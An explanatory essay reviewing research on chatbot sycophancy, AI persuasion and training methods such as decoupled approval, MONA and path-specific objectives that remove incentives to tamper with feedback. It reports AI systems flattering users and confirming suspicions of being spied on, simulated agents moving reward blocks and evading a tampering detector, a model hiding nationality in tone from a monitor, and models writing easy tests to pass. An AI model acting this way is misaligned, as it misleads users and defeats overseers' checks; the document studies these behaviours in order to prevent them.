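Chatbots flattered people well before April 2025. In 2023, a team led by Mrinank Sharma introduced a set of tests called SycophancyEval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) describes and reuses it. Separate tests check whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one, backs down when the user questions its answer, or judges a poem or an argument more favourably when the user claims to like it or to have written it. Sharma's team found that models changed correct answers under pressure and judged work more favourably when users said it was their own. The team also found that people's recorded preferences can favour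 replies that agree with the user even when they are no more truthful.

Naveed and Fain ran these and other tests on GPT-5.4-mini, a newer OpenAI model, with different system prompts. The table compares the model's results when it had no special instructions, when it was told to put accuracy first, and when it was told to put agreement first.

| Test | Accuracy first | No special instructions | Agreement first |
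|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user's stated view (50% would be neutral) | 54.8% | 71.7% | 89.5% |
| Gives more positive feedback on work after the user says "I really like" it | 65.2% | 94.7% | 90.4% |
| Takes the side of whichever party to a conflict is asking | 19.4% | 24.6% | 62.7% |
| Gives the right answer after repeated challenges | 81.9% | 59.6% | 8.7% |
| Gives the right answer to ordinary exam-style questions | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% |

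The instructions barely affected the model's accuracy on ordinary questions, so its agreement with users' mistakes was mostly not due to ignorance. Without special instructions, it was already highly sycophantic about users' work. Naveed and Fain tested only this model, so their results can't show whether the problem has shrunk since 2025.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied a broader kind of flattery, in which a model endorses what a person has done. They tested 11 models from seven developers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that every one of these posters had behaved badly, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the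 time on average. When the models took a clear position on statements describing things like lying to an employer or forging a signature, they endorsed the behavior 47% of the time.

The models that Cheng, Lee and colleagues used in their 2025 preprint included a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, five months before the update that flattered users.

### What flattery does to people

Cheng and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people, in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored, on seven-point scales, when the AI endorsed their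 behaviour than when it criticised it.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to apologise or make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of these messages after criticism and in 50% after endorsement. A warmer tone made no significant difference to these judgements. People trusted a reply less if the researchers told them an AI had written it, but the reply influenced them just as much.

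People nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality than the critical ones. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the flattering AI 6–9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Many described it as objective or honest. In the imagined disputes, the flattering replies were lightly edited replies from the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Ordinary replies from before the update could therefore win approval while making people less willing to apologise.

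The experiments compared praise with criticism and had no neutral condition because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, according to the preprint, the researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Part of the difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. In the imagined disputes, the criticism at least matched the majority's verdict, but nobody knew who was right in the real conflicts, and a chatbot that always blames the user could be as misleading as one that never does. The researchers measured people's intentions immediately after a single exchange, so they can't say whether the effect lasted or how anyone treated the other person.

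Naveed and Fain made a comparison closer to the choice a developer faces. They asked 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with GPT-5.4-mini under one of several system prompts. The version told to put accuracy first scored 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, while the version without special instructions scored 4.41 and 4.26. Versions told to be more sycophantic scored no higher than the ordinary one, which suggests that extra flattery adds little to satisfaction or trust once a chatbot is already agreeable.

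The chatbot's attitude had less effect on what people thought. Participants changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between the versions. They became less confident in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% with the ordinary one, though the evidence for an overall difference in these drops was weaker after correcting for multiple tests. Another 198 people used the chatbot to improve two emails, and the final quality was about the same with every version. With only about 50 people per version, the studies could have missed modest effects. Naveed and Fain also cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which sycophantic political conversations made people's views more extreme and more certain.

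People may have disliked being contradicted, or they may have disliked only how the accuracy-first version contradicted them. Naveed and Fain can't tell which, because their instructions changed the chatbot's manner as well as its tendency to agree. If the manner was the problem, a developer could make a candid chatbot more popular without making it less candid.

### Serious cases in real conversations

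Experiments like these don't show how often flattery leads to serious trouble in everyday use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and Claude models read and rated the conversations so researchers didn't have to see them. More than 95% of the ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale, which is a lenient standard.

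The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs about reality, replace their own value judgements, or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe risk was of distorted beliefs, which they found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. At the 0.076% rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

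Claude most often risked distorting people's beliefs by sycophantically agreeing with them, and it rarely made things up. In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were spying on them. Claude described ordinary coincidences as proof, and the users came back with more elaborate suspicions for it to confirm.

These figures measure the risk of harm, not harm itself. Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. For example, some people sent romantic messages that Claude had written and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. Treating regret as a sign that someone acted against their values is a normative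 assumption, though a fairly modest one.

Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The pattern changed when there were signs of actual harm:

| What the conversation showed | Share of thumbs up |
|---|---|
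| A risk of distorted beliefs, value judgements or actions | Above average |
| The user had adopted distorted beliefs | Above average |
| The user had made value judgements or acted against their own values | Well below average |

Many of the conversations in the last row contained expressions of regret, which probably explains the low ratings. Someone who comes to believe in a conspiracy has no such reason to complain, and may be grateful to the chatbot for revealing it. Training on these ratings would therefore discourage some of the harm that users notice, but reward harm that they don't. However, each rating applies to a whole conversation, and the researchers didn't ask anyone to rate a conversation again months later. They also can't tell how the same people would have rated a more candid reply.

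They also tested whether a standard reward model would discourage this behaviour. They wrote 360 conversations in which a user invited Claude to confirm a doubtful belief or make a personal decision for them, and Claude wrote 32 replies to each. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies then picked the best reply from samples of increasing size. The share of picked replies that took over the user's judgement hardly changed as the samples grew, though it would have fallen if the reward model had given such replies low scores. The reward model didn't strongly favour these replies, as raw user ratings might have, but it didn't reliably reject them either.

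### Out-arguing debate champions

A chatbot could also win approval by changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current models can do this, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again.

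The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more. The AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a separate experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers who had raised money for a living increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

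The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the unrestricted version. The more factual claims a persuader made, the more people changed their opinions, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People were also very bad at noticing when their partner made things up, and the evaluators in the experiments by Wen and colleagues had similar trouble spotting wrong answers.

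The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. By then, the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

These results are evidence that models can persuade people, but the researchers instructed them to, so the results don't show that a chatbot would try to change its users' minds without such an instruction. The effects faded, which suggests that a single conversation usually doesn't change people for long enough to count as feedback tampering. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test what happens when someone talks to the same persuasive chatbot every day.

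### A bug or feedback gaming?

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's second account to a good report on a technical outage, except that the fault was a "personality bug". Much of the evidence fits this description. OpenAI combined changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, ignored its testers' doubts, and reversed the update in less than a week. OpenAI did not suggest in either account that the model planned to manipulate anyone.

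Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models differently, as ones that may exploit quirks in human evaluators to look better without improving their answers. This is close to feedback gaming, which doesn't require a model to plan anything. The April update seems to be an example because the ratings were part of the reward, users in the trial approved of the result, and the replies were worse by OpenAI's own standards.

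It is uncertain how much the ratings contributed to the flattery. The other changes might have produced most of it by themselves, in which case the model pleased people without having learned to do so from their ratings. OpenAI could find out by training two otherwise identical versions, one with the ratings and one without. Until someone publishes such a comparison, feedback gaming is the more likely explanation but not an established one. The update could also be both a product error and a case of feedback gaming, because a mistake in weighting the reward signals could have led the model to game its feedback.

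The quick reversal is only partly reassuring. OpenAI noticed the problem after the chatbot suddenly became more flattering to a very large number of people. Users and staff would have found the problem much harder to notice if the change had been gradual, or if the chatbot had flattered only those who responded well to it, as the chatbot trained on simulated users did. Reversing the update also didn't remove the milder sycophancy that Cheng and colleagues found in an earlier GPT-4o and in other companies' models.

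There is less evidence of feedback tampering. OpenAI reported no lasting change in its users' judgement, and the experiments on flattery didn't follow people over time. The closest cases are the Claude users who adopted distorted beliefs and still tended to give a thumbs up. But many of them already had the suspicions that Claude confirmed, and single conversations can't show how long the beliefs lasted.

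## Training designs that stop an agent from gaining by influencing its supervisor

OpenAI could withdraw its April 2025 update because people noticed the flattery. But a developer can't penalise influence that nobody notices, so researchers, many of them at DeepMind, have looked for training methods under which an agent gains nothing by influencing its supervisor.

### Feedback made of blocks

Most simulators deliver the reward through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect, which makes them useless for studying tampering. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-dimensional world without such a channel. All feedback passes through "registers", objects the agent can push, carry or throw. The usual register is a pair of blocks, and the gap between them represents a number. To give a rating of 5, the supervisor puts the second block 5 units from the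 first block's original position, and the agent then reads the gap.

Moving the second block corrupts one reading, because the next rating puts the block back, but moving the first makes every later reading wrong. Kumar and colleagues use the blocks to represent someone like the user of an automated assistant, whose answers an agent could distort briefly or whose preferences it could change permanently.

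Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, trained agents to collect apples in this world. Small apples were worth 1 each. Standing on a sensor opened a door to a large apple worth 10, which ended the episode, so the best plan was to collect the small apples first. An ordinary agent that read its reward from the blocks ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them around. It tampered in 78% of episodes. Its true reward averaged 1.0, compared with 14.8 for a similar agent with a secure reward.

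The researchers counted an episode as tampering if any reading differed from the true feedback by more than 10. By that measure, even the agent with the secure reward tampered in 6% of episodes, presumably by bumping into the blocks on its way to the apples.

They also tried penalising tampering. They trained a neural network to detect it, subtracted a penalty when the network's output suggested tampering, and ended the episode if the estimated probability was above 50%. The detector caught every episode with tampering when they tested it on an ordinary agent it had not been trained on. But an agent trained against the detector learned to spin between the two blocks and move each one a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without setting off the detector. Filtering had a similar effect on the booking chatbot, which learned subtler ways to hide its failures.

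### Rating one action while taking another

Uesato and colleagues proposed a different remedy, called decoupled approval. Approval here is a rating of an action that already takes its later consequences into account, so training can maximise each rating separately instead of adding up future ones. At every step:

1. The agent draws an action from its policy and carries it out.
2. It independently draws another action from the same policy and asks the supervisor how good that one would be.
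3. The supervisor rates the action in the question. The agent reads the rating, which the action it carried out may have corrupted.
4. Training makes the action in the question more or less likely, depending on the rating. The action the agent carried out gets no credit.

Suppose Nora's assistant can comment on her letter, which she would honestly rate 3, or tell her a joke, which she would honestly rate 1. The joke also puts her in such a good mood that she adds 10 to whatever she rates next. In ordinary training she rates what the assistant has just done, so the comment gets 3 and the joke gets 11. With decoupled approval, an assistant that picks each action half the time is equally likely to face any of these cases:

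| What the assistant does | What Nora rates | Her honest rating | The rating she gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | A comment | 3 | 3 |
| Comments | A joke | 1 | 1 |
| Jokes | A comment | 3 | 13 |
| Jokes | A joke | 1 | 11 |

The comment now averages 8 and the joke 6. Nora's good mood still inflates both averages by 5, but the true difference of 2 remains, so training favours the comment.

The proof follows the same reasoning. In a policy-gradient method, each rating pushes the policy in the direction *g*(*k*) that makes the rated action *k* more likely. If δ(*k*) is the honest rating and *c* is the corruption, the average push is

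E[(δ(*k*) + *c*) *g*(*k*)] = E[δ(*k*) *g*(*k*)] + E[*c*] E[*g*(*k*)]

The corruption becomes a separate term because the agent draws *k* independently of the action that caused *c*. The average of *g*(*k*) is zero, since a policy can't make every action more likely at once, so the last term vanishes. This leaves the same update that uncorrupted ratings would have given.

This argument requires the corruption to add the same amount whichever action the supervisor is rating. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real situations, because some actions, which they call self-aggrandising, raise their own ratings in particular. Suppose the joke doesn't improve Nora's mood but persuades her that jokes are the best kind of help, adding 10 to her next rating if it is of a joke. The comment then always gets 3, and the joke averages 1 + 10*p*, where *p* is the share of the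 time the assistant jokes. At *p* = 0.5 the joke averages 6, so training favours it, but below *p* = 0.2 the comment still has the higher average. Uesato and colleagues suggest that decoupled approval may remain safe when self-aggrandising actions are rare enough.

Keeping jokes rare protects Nora only if the persuasion wears off before her next rating. The proof doesn't cover persuasion that lasts, where one success raises every later rating of a joke to 11, however seldom the assistant jokes. Feedback tampering would probably have a lasting effect on a real person, since an assistant that teaches Nora to resent criticism raises her opinion of praise and lowers her opinion of candour.

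The experiments with apples went well, as the table shows for agents trained with policy gradients and for the ordinary agents.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, reward read from blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it just took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with a secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

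Most of the improvement came from maximising each rating separately. Agents trained this way without decoupling had no reason to walk over to the blocks, but they grabbed blocks when collecting apples brought them close. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. Agents trained with Q-learning showed the same pattern, with tampering falling from 26% before decoupling to 12% after.

The supervisor in these experiments was a neural network that had already learned the task from secure rewards, so it could assign a value to every action. A human supervisor would have to judge actions that never happened and predict what they would have led to. Decoupled approval assumes that the AI influences all of people's answers equally, which is a weaker assumption than that it doesn't influence them at all. It still assumes that people have one stable reward function, make only random errors,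 and know enough to judge. If Nora preferred praise to candour before she met the assistant, decoupled approval will teach the assistant to praise her. It also wouldn't protect the few users in the therapy experiment who rewarded encouragement from the start.

### Marking the working

Asking people to rate each step of a task, not just its result, is closer to how developers already train language models. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches on school maths problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They rewarded one model only for correct final answers and trained another to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. The models gave wrong answers about equally often, 23.5% and 22.3% of the time. But when the final answer was right, the first model's reasoning contained a mistake 19.8% of the time, compared with 11.4%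 for the second. In one problem, the first model claimed that there are "2 days in a day" but still correctly worked out how many face masks someone uses in two days.

The researchers also paid people to mark the first serious mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, and trained a reward model on these marks. When this reward model was used to pick the best of 96 attempts by the imitating model, the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning fell to 3.5%. A reward model trained only on whether the final answer was right did almost as well, at 4.4%. This second reward model's predictions matched people's marks on individual steps more often than they matched the final results it was trained on.

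Uesato and colleagues point out that this last result may not carry over to subjects outside mathematics. A wrong step in a calculation rarely leads to the right answer, so rewarding right answers indirectly rewards good steps. But an agent can satisfy a user by manipulating them, so rewarding user satisfaction can also reward manipulation.

They argue that rating each step removes the agent's reason to tamper. If Nora rates her assistant on her overall satisfaction after a month, it gains by making her easier to satisfy. If she rates each action on its merits, changing her preferences may raise her ratings of later actions, but not her rating of the action that changed them. They didn't test this, because their experiments used maths problems, which don't involve anyone's preferences. The argument depends on training each step separately. If a developer adds up the ratings of all the steps,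 the agent can still gain from an early step that raises later ratings.

### Forecasts in place of results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this condition into a training method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent picks the action *a* in state *s* with the highest value of

r(*s*, *a*) + expected later rewards

In MONA, the supervisor's forecast takes the place of the later rewards:

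r(*s*, *a*) + approval(*s*, *a*)

The approval is the supervisor's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects, made without seeing what actually follows.

Suppose Nora's assistant has two conversations with her. If it gives candid help in both, she rates each 6. If it spends the first persuading her that critics are hostile, she rates that conversation 4, but then rates praise 10 in the second. Ordinary training adds up the ratings, so it favours persuasion (4 + 10 = 14) over candid help (6 + 6 = 12). MONA scores the first conversation on its own rating, 6 or 4, plus whatever later benefit Nora expects from it. She has no reason to expect much benefit from a lecture about critics, so MONA favours candid help.

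The supervisor's approval distinguishes MONA from an app optimized only for the next click. Such an app would use a misleading headline because its objective doesn't include the loss of trust that follows. A supervisor who foresees that loss can give the headline a low rating, and can reward a dull question whose answer will be useful next week.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In two of them the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, by now an old model.

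- **Writing tests and then code.** The model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then a program, and the program's reward depended on passing those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA it earned less reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.
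- **Deciding on loans.** The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality found nothing. With MONA, changing the stated nationality made little difference to its decisions.
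- **Pushing a box into a hole.** A camera ended the task once it saw a box go in. A simple agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and scored with both. The short-sighted agent scored once, as intended.

Both kinds of training used the same ratings, so the difference came from whether early steps got credit for later rewards. In the loan task, the researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still hid the information in its tone, probably because it tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

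MONA stops working if the approval depends on real results. In another version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on what a frozen copy of the model decided after reading the rewritten application. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy. A similar problem could arise if a supervisor asked a prediction market for forecasts. Traders who spotted the hidden signal would correctly predict a high reward, and the supervisor would unknowingly approve the trick. OpenAI's promise to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction has the same weakness, because it also relies on results.

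MONA limits performance, because an agent trained with it can learn a long-term strategy only if the supervisor sees why each step is useful. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took the move for a blunder and later called it brilliant. MONA would probably never teach such a move, because no supervisor would have approved it. In the loan task, the model lost accuracy that it could get only by using nationality, and nobody wanted it to have that accuracy. When a developer can measure results reliably, as in Go, the lost performance matters and MONA offers little benefit.

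Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the incentive to influence later ratings but not the current one, so a model can still gain by making the supervisor overrate its current action. They say MONA can't prevent sycophancy, which takes only one flattering reply. The supervisor must therefore be stable, unbiased and well informed at each step, and must also predict the consequences of the model's actions. A developer could also accidentally undo the protection. If a company trains several versions with MONA and keeps whichever has the happiest users after six months, it selects for long-term influence, as Krueger and colleagues found with their short-sighted recommenders.

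In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the AI systems of the time. They thought those systems were too weak, and their tasks too low-stakes, to justify the method's drawbacks. They expected MONA to matter more once agents could defeat the checks on them. Their advice now looks less sound, because in incidents in 2026 AI agents considered how they were scored.

### Ignoring one route to the reward

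A designer may want an agent to plan ahead in most respects and ignore only its influence on people. To do this, the designer needs a way to tell where the agent has an incentive to influence someone. *Agent Incentives* (2021), by Everitt and four colleagues, gives a test based on the arrow diagrams described earlier. When the agent makes a single decision, it can have an incentive to control some item X only if a chain of arrows runs from its action to X and on to the reward.

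If there is no such chain, the agent has nothing to gain by controlling X, so a designer can rely on the test to rule out that incentive. If there is a chain, the incentive is possible but not certain, because the diagram shows what affects what but not how strongly or in which direction. The proof shows that it is possible with a single example, in which every item in the chain copies the one before it.

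An incentive to control X is also different from an intention to control it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention by the agent's reasons for choosing its policy, whereas an incentive depends on whether the best policies would gain or lose from controlling X. Both require the same kind of causal chain, so removing that chain rules out both.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove the chain from the agent's calculations while leaving it in the world. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say how it ought to be and easy to harm by deliberate action, such as someone's political beliefs. The agent scores each action *a* by

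U(*a*, Z(*ā*))

where U is the total reward and Z(*ā*) is the delicate part as it would have been if the agent had taken some default action *ā*. Since *a* doesn't appear inside Z, the agent gets no credit for reward it would gain by changing Z.

In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1 and the short way is worth 10, but someone is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent plans as though the person will stay on the path whatever it does. Pushing then achieves nothing in its plan, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, because it ignores only changes it would cause itself. It doesn't help the person out of the river.

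For Nora, the delicate part would be her attitude to criticism. Suppose she would rate praise 5 if nobody had persuaded her that critics are hostile. The assistant would then value persuasion followed by praise at 4 + 5 = 9, which is less than the 12 it expects from candid help. It would use this value even though Nora would actually have given persuasion and praise 14. Decoupled approval and the remedy for the child who asks its parents are similar designs. That remedy fixes the reward function according to what would have happened under a default policy.

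The designer must predict how the delicate part would have developed under the default. Experiments on real people generally can't show this more than one step ahead, so the designer needs a simulation and must trust its assumptions. In return, the method relaxes the assumption that people have a fixed reward function, since Nora's tastes may drift on their own if the designer can predict the drift. It also drops the assumption that the AI has no influence on her answers, but still treats the ratings she would have given as unbiased and well informed.

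Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea on Krueger's simulated news site. They treated users' interests as delicate but let the recommender try to win users' loyalty. Over 100 runs, users' interests shifted less than without the method, though still a good deal, and accuracy barely fell. Even random recommendations shifted interests, so the method is safe only if an agent's side effects on people are usually harmless. The researchers mention that the articles a user finds most interesting might also be the ones that would radicalise him. A recommender could then radicalise him just by picking the articles that interest him most.

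### Learning from users for longer, or not acting at all

These designs limit what an agent can learn from the consequences of its actions. By contrast, the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argued in 2025 that agents should learn continually from experience, with rewards based on what happens in the world instead of people's judgements in advance. In their proposal, as TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) describes it, the agent adjusts its reward function in response to the user's feedback and changing goals. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, they think continual interaction could make AI safer, because an agent could notice unintended consequences and adapt, and users could refine its reward function.

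This would help with an honest mistake. If Nora's assistant seeks interviews for jobs she no longer wants, her complaints would correct it, whereas an agent with a fixed reward function would carry on. The proposal also drops the doubtful assumption that people's goals never change. But it depends more than the other designs do on the AI not influencing those goals. An agent whose reward function follows its user's goals can gain by changing them, which makes the learning process riggable in Armstrong's sense. User feedback can't correct this if the user is content with the change.

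The researcher Steven Byrnes objects that nobody has yet described a reward function that would stop a superintelligent agent of this kind from trying to kill its programmers and users. He imagines an agent that gets a reward whenever someone presses a red button. The agent would probably come to want the button pressed, and would seize the button if it could. He thinks it wouldn't necessarily want to cut the wire behind the button and trigger the reward directly, because it learned to value the pressing. If the reward comes from Nora's approval instead, the agent might care that she sincerely approves and still do whatever it takes to make her approve.

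A critic replied that this seemed fragile, since a slightly cleverer agent might shift its attention from the button to the wire. Byrnes answered that people can understand exactly how an addictive drug works without wanting to try it, because they judge the idea by the values they already have. He also thinks a solution probably exists, since some very capable and ambitious people have good values. Both accept that an agent that tried the wire once would want to try it again.

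Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers build AI that predicts without pursuing goals. Such a system could estimate the chance that Nora's letter gets her an interview, but it would gain nothing by influencing her opinion of the estimate. Someone would still have to decide what to ask it, and inferring what Nora wants from its predictions about her behaviour would require normative assumptions.

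Predictions can also influence people. If the system predicts that Nora has no chance at a job, she may not apply, which would make the prediction come true. If developers trained the system on such results, it could become more accurate by making discouraging, self-fulfilling predictions, even if accuracy were its only goal. Uesato and colleagues mention a precaution from 2017 that works much like decoupled approval, in which developers never train the system on an answer the supervisor has seen. The system would then learn only from predictions that Nora never read.
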